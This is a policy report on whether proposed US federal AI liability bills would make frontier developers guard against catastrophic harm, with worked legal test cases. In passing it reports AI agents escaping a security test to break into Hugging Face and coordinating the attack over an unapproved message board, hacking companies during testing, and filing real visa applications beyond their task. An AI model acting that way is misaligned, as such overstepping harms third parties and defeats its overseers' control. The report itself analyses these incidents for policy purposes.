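# Would US federal AI liability bills deter catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

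## How liability is meant to prevent harm, and why the question is asked of AI

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. In the United States it comes mainly from tort law, which lets an injured person sue the party responsible even if the two had no contract. State judges developed most of these rules case by case, but Congress can add to them or override them. Several bills would do so for artificial intelligence. Most deal with harm to consumers and children, or with the use of personal data. A few newer proposals focus on frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

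Tort law compensates victims, and it can also deter harm, because the legal costs a company expects to face affect how much care it takes beforehand. This is easy to accept for car crashes and faulty appliances, but much less obvious for an unlikely disaster that would cost more than the company responsible could ever pay. Some of the people who build frontier models say that their work carries a risk of such a disaster.

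### What a plaintiff has to show

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, explains negligence using the example of a motorist who kills someone while looking at a phone instead of the road. Under negligence, people are liable only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. The victim's family, as plaintiff, must show that the driver owed other people a duty of care, that he breached it, that they suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused it. To prove causation, the family must show both that the death would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough that the driver could reasonably have anticipated the result. If the family succeeds, the court awards it money, called damages.

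Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of someone who blasts dynamite and hits a neighbor with the rubble. The blaster must pay even if he took every reasonable precaution, because courts class blasting as "abnormally dangerous". A weaker version applies to ordinary products. A person whose new toaster catches fire need not prove that the seller was careless, but must prove a defect, meaning a flaw in design, production or warnings that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. For an AI model, proving a defect may be nearly as hard as proving carelessness.

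Most awards consist of compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's loss. A driver who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a fence owes its owner $3,000. Courts add punitive damages, to punish or deter, only for especially bad conduct. Someone who deliberately punches a bystander owes the dental bill and may owe punitive damages as well. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have been reluctant to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses such as lost revenue. This limit matters for AI because much of the damage from a large cyberattack could be purely economic.

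### The deterrence argument

Suppose a company with $500 million in assets sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user by operating websites and accounts. Each year the agent has a 2% chance of wrecking the systems of outside businesses and causing $50 million of harm. The company could spend $300,000 on testing, which would halve the chance of an accident, and a further $400,000 on monitoring, which would halve it again. If the company must pay for all the harm it causes, its yearly costs are as follows.

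| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of accident | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Testing | $300,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | $700,000 | 0.5% | $250,000 | $950,000 |

The company buys the testing, which costs $300,000 and saves $500,000 in expected damages, but not the monitoring, which costs $400,000 and saves $250,000. More generally, a company that spends *x* on care, has an accident with probability *p(x)* and would owe the full harm *H* will choose the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)H*. That sum is also the total cost to everyone, including victims, so the company's cheapest choice is also the best one for society. Economists say that such a company internalizes the harm. Without liability, the company's cheapest choice is to do nothing, which leaves strangers with an expected loss of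 $1 million a year.

In this example, both negligence and strict liability lead the company to test, provided that the court knows the figures. Under negligence, a company that tested has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so its yearly cost is $300,000. Under strict liability, it also pays the remaining $500,000. If the agent earned $400,000 a year before these costs, the company would sell it under negligence but withdraw it under strict liability. Withdrawal is the better outcome because the agent costs society $800,000 a year.

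Weil has made the fullest case for applying this reasoning to AI. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, he points out that the price a developer and its customer agree on leaves out the risk to third parties. Liability makes the developer bear the cost of that risk. In his view, its main advantage over detailed regulation is that the government does not need to know which steps make a system safe. The developer has most of the expertise and will look for those steps itself, or wait six months for better tools if it cannot find them.

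He accepts that lawsuits work badly for some harms. Every driver pollutes the air a little, and millions of people each suffer a little from it, so a fuel tax works better than millions of lawsuits. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, he argued that harm from AI will probably be more concentrated than pollution and easier to trace to a particular system and the people behind it. He also conceded there that current tort law falls short in deterring very large harms. The worked example does not show this problem, because the company in it has ten times the money it could ever owe.

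### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk means a small chance of mass death or of losses in the billions of dollars or more. Discussion of AI centers on three ways this could happen. Someone could use a model's expert help to make a biological weapon. People using AI agents, or the agents themselves, could mount a cyberattack large enough to shut down hospitals or power supplies. Or developers could lose control of a system and be unable to stop it from acting against their instructions.

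Lawmakers need a numerical threshold for catastrophic harm, and each federal proposal sets its own. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

A threshold of this kind covers events of very different sizes. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil on AXRP, pointed out that US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. Court awards for a death tend to be somewhat lower. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths come to $500 million, which Google could easily pay, while a million deaths come to $10 trillion, which no company could pay. Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a suit. The argument that liability deters catastrophe may therefore hold for the smallest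 of these events but fail for the largest.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI agents have begun to harm strangers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice form but could not load it. It found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there over the summer, none of which the department processed (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

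The damage was nowhere near catastrophic. California officials said even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Still, the incidents raised the question of who pays when an agent does something nobody told it to do, and existing law handles that question poorly. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorization. It is hard to identify such a person when an agent acted by itself, and Fischer and Presta conclude that for the most part the companies bear no responsibility.

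Senior figures in and around the Trump administration nonetheless argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That month he also told CNBC that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had earlier described the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade as low, and at most 10%. Bessent complained that the companies issued such warnings and then wanted the government to relieve them of liability. His complaint is fair as a point about responsibility but odd as a point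 about deterrence, because extinction is the one harm for which liability could never cost a company anything.

David Sacks was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, with government help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks said they were free to slow down, but should stop seeking an antitrust waiver and an approval process that would supersede product liability. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and he calls the current fears "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In mid-October, Eastland (2026) still counted Sacks as a supporter of relying on existing law in *Trump's AI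 Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, but also found legal experts who doubted that the law was strong enough.

On October 9 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers of unspecified consequences if they did not disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm. In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for twelve months for companies that report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software vendor, so its account deserves some caution. If it is right, the threat of penalties from federal agencies has weakened, and deterrence depends more on private lawsuits.

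The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that people can support liability without opposing regulation. For the bills in Congress, though, it matters more that the administration's position refers to "existing" liability law. New liability bills would add little if that law already makes developers pay for harm. Otherwise, the administration is relying on a deterrent that Congress has yet to create.

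As of early December 2026, no federal AI liability bill has become law. The main AI-specific federal statute, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), is the Take It Down Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill from September 2025, has not passed.

After the summer's break-ins, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of another bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, the Hawley-Murphy bill would apply to developers who fail to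 put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, while Trahan's draft would apply even to those who took reasonable care. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and may take up AI liability then, though EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) doesn't mention a specific bill.

### Four conditions for deterrence

Whether any of these bills would make a frontier developer more careful depends on four conditions: the law must cover the harm, the plaintiff must be able to prove the claim, the company must be able to pay, and the company must expect the first three when it decides how much care to take. If any one is not met, the incentive is weaker.

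Weil told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that perhaps nobody would be liable under current law. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to close such gaps. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing, much as it has in computer security.

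Proof is harder while the industry has few settled norms of reasonable care, and while a model's maker, the business that adapted it and the user who gave it a task can all blame one another. But it can still be possible. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compares the problem to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event without examining the software. In the booking agent example, if victims could win only half of their valid claims, testing would save the company $250,000 in expected damages instead of $500,000. The company would then skip testing, because it costs $300,000.

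The company's ability to pay affects the calculation in the same way, because the company will ignore any part of the harm that exceeds its assets and insurance.

Expectation is the condition that people most easily overlook. A verdict comes years after the decision that led to it, so only what the company foresaw at the time can have changed that decision. Weil concludes from this that juries need not measure risk accurately, as long as their errors are not consistently too high or too low, because a developer responds to the average award it expects. But that expectation also depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. If the managers of the booking company believed that the chance of an accident was 0.2% when it was really 2%, testing would appear to save them $50,000, and they would skip it even if the court made no errors.

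## What the consumer, child-safety and privacy bills would cover in a catastrophe

A developer can expect to pay for a disaster only if some law covers it. The AI liability bills that have been before Congress longest are about chatbots, children and personal data, and none mentions catastrophes. But judges apply a statute's text rather than what its sponsors said about it, and some of the wording in these bills is broad enough to cover almost any loss.

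The broadest of these bills is the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937, 2025), a product liability bill from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also sponsor the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (S. 2367, 2025), which would let people sue companies that use their data without consent. Hawley's *GUARD Act* (S. 3062, 2026) would bar minors from "AI companions", chatbots that simulate a relationship with the user. The Republican Marsha Blackburn has drafted a much larger bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Its liability title incorporates the AI LEAD Act, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026).

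Only the GUARD Act has left committee. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). By the summer, the AI LEAD Act and the data bill had only been introduced and referred to committee, according to the bill trackers PolicyRisk (*AI LEAD Act*) and WTFVote (*AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*). Blackburn's proposal was still a discussion draft in late April, when her office published endorsements of it in *What They Are Saying*. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

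### Three test cases

A 15-year-old talks to a chatbot every night for months. The chatbot encourages him to hurt himself, and he does, at a cost of $5 million in care and suffering.

A developer tests an unreleased agent on its own computers. The agent gets out onto the internet and breaks into a shipping company's systems. The company loses $300 million to repairs and canceled business.

A terrorist asks a released model for help with a virus, and the epidemic that follows costs $5 trillion in deaths, illness and lost output.

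| | Teenager ($5 million) | Break-in during testing ($300 million) | Epidemic ($5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Likely succeeds | Probably fails, because the developer never sold the agent and the victim is a company | Uncertain; the harm qualifies but is hard to prove, and the developer could pay only a fraction |
| Personal data bill | Small claim over data at most | Fails for the company; uncertain for people whose records the agent took | Fails |
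| GUARD Act | Family cannot sue; the government can seek penalties | Fails | Fails |
| Blackburn draft, liability title | Likely succeeds | Uncertain, but probably fails | Uncertain, as under the AI LEAD Act |

### Harm and design in the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act defines harm as damage to property other than the AI system itself; physical injury, illness or death; financial or reputational injury; and mental anguish, emotional distress or a distortion of someone's behavior that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It also includes losses that follow from any of these, such as a widow's loss of her husband's companionship. The Act sets no minimum loss and no cap. Illness and deaths from an epidemic plainly fall within the definition, and the shipping company's canceled business does too, even though that loss is purely economic.

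The definition of design suits frontier models even better, because it includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and under this definition a hacking skill that nobody intended is still part of the design. The definition also covers training and testing, so a plaintiff could argue that a carelessly run test was careless design.

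### What a claimant would have to prove

A claimant can win on any of four grounds, and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. Three of the grounds are careless design, careless instructions or warnings, and breach of an express warranty, which is a promise about the product. The fourth is strict liability for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when sold or distributed. Under strict liability, the developer owes damages even if it took all possible care, and even if the victim never bought anything from it. The danger can arise from use or reasonably foreseeable misuse.

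Under this form of strict liability, the claimant must still prove a defect. For claims of careless design, the bill requires the claimant to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design, that this would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A rival's chatbot that ends conversations about self-harm would be good evidence of an alternative. The claimant can skip this step if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill does not define.

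The bill applies the alternative design test to the careless-design ground and has no matching test for the strict liability ground. Victims' lawyers would therefore prefer to plead strict liability, while developers would ask the court to apply the alternative design test there too, since many states already use it for ordinary products. If the developers won, they would escape liability whenever nobody could identify a safer way to build the model, and strict liability would add much less to negligence than a reader would expect from the words "all possible care".

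In some cases a court could infer a defect from the circumstances, without proof of exactly what went wrong. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and must not have resulted solely from other causes. The rule helps with toaster fires, because people know roughly what causes them. It is weakest for unprecedented disasters, which matter most here. It would be of little use in the first AI-assisted epidemic, for example, because there would be no earlier epidemics of that kind to show what ordinarily causes them.

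The bill would make a claimant's case easier when an AI system violates an applicable safety statute or regulation, because it treats the system as defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce. Compliance counts in the developer's favor but does not settle the case. So the bill's effect on catastrophic risk could grow if Congress or the states later set technical safety standards for frontier models, even without changes to the liability provisions.

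### The teenager and the epidemic

The teenager's parents have the kind of case the sponsors had in mind. The bill's findings refer to teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them, and in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin presented the bill as a way to protect children online. A developer need not warn of a risk that is open and obvious to the user, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to someone under 18. Terms of service that waive the right to sue would not bind the family, and the four-year limit for filing would not start until the boy turned 18. His parents would still have to prove that the chatbot was a proximate cause of his injury, which could be difficult if he was already ill. But they would have a clear route to court and a defendant that could easily pay.

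In the epidemic, the terrorist's misuse would not necessarily defeat the victims' claim, because strict liability under the bill covers misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen. Developers have warned of this misuse, so they would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The victims could propose stricter filters on questions about viruses as the alternative design, but they would have to show that the filters would have made a difference. The developer would reply with two arguments that the bill does not settle: that the terrorist could have found the same help in textbooks or another company's model, and that the proximate cause of the deaths was a deliberate crime rather than the model.

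The claimants would have to show that the product was defective when the developer sold or distributed it, which complicates cases where the developer learns of a danger later. Suppose the developer discovers six months after release that its model can help with dangerous viruses, and does nothing. If people use the model through the developer's own servers, the claimants could argue that every new session is a fresh distribution, and that the terrorist's session came after the discovery. If the developer published the model for anyone to download, it distributed the model once, before the discovery. A developer that released the model in good faith could still face strict liability if the dangerous skill was there from the start, but the bill would give it little extra reason to keep looking for problems in a model it could no longer recall.

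Even if the victims won every claim, the developer would not bear the full cost. If the developer could raise $200 billion to pay them, they would recover 4% of their losses.

### An agent that nobody had bought

The shipping company would have trouble with all four grounds, even though it has suffered financial injury and the developer ran the test badly. The developer promised the shipping company nothing, so there is no warranty. It is hard to see what warning would have helped, and the bill assesses a duty to warn by what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the product "left the developer's control", which it never did in the ordinary commercial sense. The strict liability ground requires a defect at the time of sale or distribution, and the developer had neither sold nor distributed the product. The alternative design test also refers to the time of "sale or distribution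 of the covered product by the developer", so even a claim of careless design has the same problem.

A liability rule that applies only once a model is sold could miss catastrophic risks from earlier use, when the developer knows least about what the model will do. Developers use their most capable models inside the company before anyone else does, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test.

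There are good arguments against reading the bill that way. It defines a developer as someone who builds an AI system for others or for "the person's own personal or commercial use". The quoted words would have little effect if the bill never applied to a company that kept a system to itself. The reference to a sale appears in the later test for alternative designs, not in the careless-design ground itself. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the test governs only products that went on the market, and that ordinary proof of carelessness is enough for the rest. A plaintiff could also avoid the test by using the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, since it contains no timing rule. Running an agent with hacking skills on a badly sealed network might qualify for that exception.

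The meaning of "distribution" is also open to argument, because the bill doesn't define it. Giving a model to an outside laboratory for testing, as in the case where Google's Gemini hacked three companies, is closer to distribution than running it in-house. If the escaped agent used a model already on sale, the plaintiff could point to that sale, but would have to show a defect in the version that customers received. Developers sometimes remove safeguards for a test, and a flaw that exists only in the test version would not count.

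The strict liability ground probably excludes purely internal deployment, but the careless-design ground might include it. A developer could still be sued over such deployment, though it would have a respectable defense. Congress could remove the doubt by writing "sale, distribution or first use". The data bill already has similarly broad wording, covering the training of a generative AI system that its provider sells, licenses or "otherwise" uses.

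The rules on deployers do not fill the gap. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, so a developer testing its own agent is also a deployer. But a deployer is liable in its own right only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. A company running an approved test of its own model does neither, even if it runs the test carelessly.

### Who may sue, and what happens if the developer is insolvent

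The shipping company might also have no right to sue under this bill. The bill's findings and the heading of its main liability section mention harm to businesses, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The remedies include "damages, restitution, or other compensation on behalf of individuals". Elsewhere the bill defines a claimant as any "person", including a corporation, so a court might treat the omission of companies as a drafting mistake. If it read the list literally, the company could not recover its $300 million under this bill.

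Customers whose parcels went missing could still sue over their own losses. The U.S. attorney general could seek civil penalties, for which the AI LEAD Act sets no amount, and other appropriate relief. The company could also sue under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict, but it would then face the difficulties of proving negligence, which a later section discusses. For a developer deciding how much to spend on isolating its tests, the bill would mainly add the risk of government penalties of unknown size.

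The most interesting rule for very large losses is that when a developer is insolvent or otherwise out of a court's reach, a deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. A deployer can be dismissed from a case only if, among other things, the developer can pay any likely judgment. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg told its clients in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) that deployers could seek dismissal when the developer was available and solvent.

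Suppose a bank builds its customer service on a small developer's model. If a defect in the model costs the bank's customers $2 billion and the developer has only $100 million, the bank may owe the rest. A sensible bank would therefore ask about the developer's assets and insurance before signing, and might insist on running its own tests. A developer without good answers would lose business, so the bill could indirectly make a poorly funded developer take account of losses it couldn't pay.

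The mechanism is weaker in the larger cases. The agent in the testing break-in had no outside deployer. In the epidemic, if the terrorist used the developer's own website, he is the only other deployer. If he reached the model through a large cloud company, that company might contribute a lot of money toward damages, but $5 trillion would probably bankrupt it too.

### The data bill

The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would protect individuals against the use of their data without express prior consent. Covered data means information that anyone could reasonably link to a person and copyrighted work an individual has created. Senator Hawley's office presented the bill as a remedy for creators and consumers in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*. A successful plaintiff would receive actual damages, three times the profits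 from the use of the data, or $1,000, whichever is largest. The court could add punitive damages and legal fees. Agreements that force people into arbitration or stop them from joining a class action would have no effect.

These sums could become enormous. If a developer trained a model on the posts of 50 million people without valid consent, it would owe at least $50 billion. But it would owe the same amount whether the model had excellent safeguards against bioterrorism or none. The developer could reduce the amount by using less data or asking permission, but not by spending another $10 million on testing for dangerous skills. Victims of the epidemic might collect $1,000 each if the developer had trained on their blogs, but no victim could claim for the illness itself.

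The teenager would be in much the same position. If the developer used his conversations for training without valid consent, he could sue over that use. He might also argue that the chatbot exploited his personal data to manipulate him and that his injury is therefore part of his actual damages, but this would require a very broad reading of a law about consent.

The bill could unexpectedly apply to the break-in if the agent copied personal data. It covers anyone who "appropriates, uses, collects, processes" such data without consent, and it does not require carelessness, a defect or a sale. If the agent copied the records of 200,000 of the shipping company's customers, each could ask for at least $1,000, for a total of at least $200 million. The developer would argue that it had not collected anything because the agent had acted against instructions, and it is unclear whether a court would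 attribute the agent's act to the developer. The bill would not support a claim if the agent shut down the company's ships without copying personal data, although that could cause far more damage.

### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a bill to protect minors, would apply to companies that make a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers". They would have to check the age of people who use AI companions, keep minors from using them, and tell every user that the chatbot is not human. The U.S. attorney general could seek restitution and civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation. State attorneys general could ask a court to order a company to stop its violations, but could not seek money. The bill gives individuals no right to sue.

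The bill also creates crimes, with fines of up to $250,000 per offense. One is making a chatbot available to the public while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-injury, imminent violence or homicide. This covers the teenager's case if the developer knew of the problem or ignored clear signs of it. The fines could add up if many children were involved. The teenager's parents would have no claim of their own and would depend on a prosecutor to bring a case.

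The bill does not cover the agent in the test, because that agent was not public. It would not cover the epidemic either, because helping an adult make a virus is not an offense under the bill. Even if the terrorist were 17 and the chatbot had talked him into making the virus, a single maximum fine would equal one twenty-millionth of the loss. The attorney general could not extend the bill to such cases by regulation, because the bill forbids rules on the development or general operation of AI systems beyond the duties and offenses it lists.

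The committee made the bill even less applicable to internal deployment. The version it reported in May 2026, still titled *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), prints both the old and new wording. The 2025 wording made it a crime to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot that the company knew encouraged suicide or violence. The new wording drops design and development and raises the maximum fine above $100,000. Dropping them is reasonable in a bill about children, who encounter chatbots only after release. But of these bills, this one has the most support in the Senate and the least bearing on catastrophic risk.

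A second Senate committee action on four child-safety proposals that partly concern chatbots set up a conflict with a package the House had already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. But by late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was one on electricity costs, News From The States reported in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

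### Blackburn's liability title

Senator Blackburn's draft covers liability and catastrophic risk in separate titles. Title VII, on liability, has the same main headings as the AI LEAD Act, according to the contents list her office published. Title VII would let government lawyers and "private actors" sue over defective design, failure to warn, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous products, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Barnes & Thornburg found in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) that Title VII also includes the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs and joint liability for developers and deployers who both contribute to a harm.

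The outcomes in the three cases are therefore much the same. The phrase "private actors" could include the shipping company, which would remove one of its two problems. But if the phrase only loosely describes the AI LEAD Act's list of individuals and classes, both problems would remain. The draft's separate duty of care for chatbot developers would not help the company, because that duty concerns foreseeable harm to users.

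Title VI covers loss of control and adversaries' use of AI as a weapon. It would require developers of advanced systems to join a Department of Energy evaluation program and bar them from deploying a system until they complied. Those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Barnes & Thornburg. In *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Blackburn's office lists the liability title under "Protecting Children" and the evaluation program under "Protecting Communities", so she evidently saw disasters as a matter for government testing.

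The separation may not be complete, because a court might treat the evaluation rules as a safety statute. The AI LEAD Act's rule on noncompliance would then make a system that had skipped evaluation defective with respect to the risks the program addresses, and victims of the epidemic would find it much easier to prove their claims. The daily fine is also a better deterrent than damages in one respect, because a developer would pay it before any disaster, while it still had the money.

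### Punitive damages, insurance and minimum assets

None of these bills would require a developer to hold insurance, post a bond or keep a minimum amount of money available for victims. The AI LEAD Act's rule on insolvent developers comes closest, but it makes someone else pay after the harm occurs and still lets a developer operate with too little money to compensate victims.

Only the data bill expressly provides for punitive damages, and only for misuse of data. It sets no formula for them, so the limits would come from the courts and the Constitution. The AI LEAD Act allows "damages, restitution, or other compensation", which suggests that it would authorize only compensation. A plaintiff could still seek punitive damages in a state claim brought alongside the federal one. The GUARD Act punishes violations with fines and civil penalties, all of which go to the government. Blackburn's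 office mentions neither punitive damages nor insurance in its summary of her liability title.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would not pay for the full risk of causing losses larger than it could cover. Suppose a test failure usually causes $10 million of harm but could, with bad luck, cause $5 trillion. If it caused $10 million, the developer would owe at most that amount, with nothing added for the disaster it had risked. If it caused $5 trillion, the developer would go bankrupt before paying the full amount.

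### The best case for the bills

Supporters of the AI LEAD Act can argue that no new statute about catastrophes is needed. Nothing in the Act's text excludes mass death from the harms it covers. It treats unexpected abilities as part of a product's design, lets bystanders sue, and can hold a careful developer liable for a defect it did not find. The Supreme Court has often applied broad statutes beyond the problems that prompted them. In 1985, it let one ordinary business sue another under RICO, a law Congress had passed against organized crime, because the text covered the case.

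The bill would also apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm and the conduct came earlier. Most statutes don't cover conduct from before they take effect, but under this bill a developer that sees a 30% chance of passage next year has some reason to take care now. The courts might limit this rule, but the possibility of liability for earlier conduct would still affect what a cautious company expects to pay.

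A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits over teenagers may build better monitoring, keep better records and give its safety staff the power to delay a release. These precautions could also help catch a terrorist or a runaway agent, though age checks and warnings about emotional dependence would not. How much the bills reduced catastrophic risk in this way would depend on which precautions companies found cheapest, and the GUARD Act in particular steers them toward age checks.

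The case for these bills is strongest for medium-sized disasters that begin with a released product. Suppose the break-in instead involved an agent that a developer had sold to the public, and a defect led it to drain $1,500 from each of 200,000 people's bank accounts. The loss would again be $300 million, but this time there would have been a sale, the victims would be individuals who could sue as a class, and financial injury would count as harm. A large developer could pay the whole amount, so the AI LEAD Act would give it a good reason to find the defect before selling the agent.

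## Proposals for strict or heightened liability on frontier developers

The consumer bills are poorly suited to damage an agent does before it is sold, as in the Hugging Face break-in. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), more than 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing used an unapproved message board to coordinate the attack, and about 700 carried it out. By December, members of Congress had made three proposals to hold developers liable for this kind of conduct.

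The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, would extend federal hacking law to the companies that build and run AI agents. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct), according to her press release on Targeted News Service. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a broad safety bill whose later draft includes a liability provision.

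The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written two model bills for state legislatures to copy. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability for disasters. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat frontier models as products and require proof of a defect. Neither is before Congress, but Congress could borrow their wording.

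The table applies all five to two of the earlier test cases, the escaped test agent that costs a shipping company $300 million and the AI-assisted epidemic that costs $5 trillion.

| | Hawley-Murphy bill | CLAIM Act draft | SAFE AI Act draft | ARCH Act | Institute's product bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Hacking victims, probably including companies; prosecutors can bring charges | Third parties | Probably third parties | Anyone who suffers the harm; state attorney general | Anyone who can sue under state product law |
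| Harm | Hacking | Harm by agents | A model's unintended actions against third parties | Catastrophic harm only | Any harm within state product law |
| Fault | Poor safeguards, if the developer knew or should have known the agent could hack | None | Unclear | None | Product defect |
| Internal deployment | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes, by implication | Uncertain |
| Security for payment | None reported | None reported | None reported | Frontier developers share liability | Deployers and distributors share liability |
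| $300 million break-in | Likely succeeds | Likely succeeds | Likely succeeds | Probably fails | Uncertain |
| $5 trillion epidemic | Fails | Uncertain | Uncertain | Best chance, but the developer can pay only a fraction | Uncertain, and the same limit on payment |

### A hacking law for agents

When Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, he compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). His new bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act instead, which helps the shipping company a great deal. That law already lets victims of hacking, including companies, sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. Its definition of loss covers the cost of restoring a system and the revenue lost while the system is down, and it doesn't require that anyone sold a product. If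 the bill attaches its new duties to this existing right to sue, the company can claim its $300 million.

Criminal charges over a hack by AI agents are hard to bring today because prosecutors must prove that a person intended the break-in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not look to the current statute for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, was more hopeful, arguing that the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it had no idea they were capable of it, but that no company could say so after a second, third or fourth incident.

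The bill would lower the standard, though accounts differ on how far. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), published just before the announcement, reported that Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack, and that operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage.

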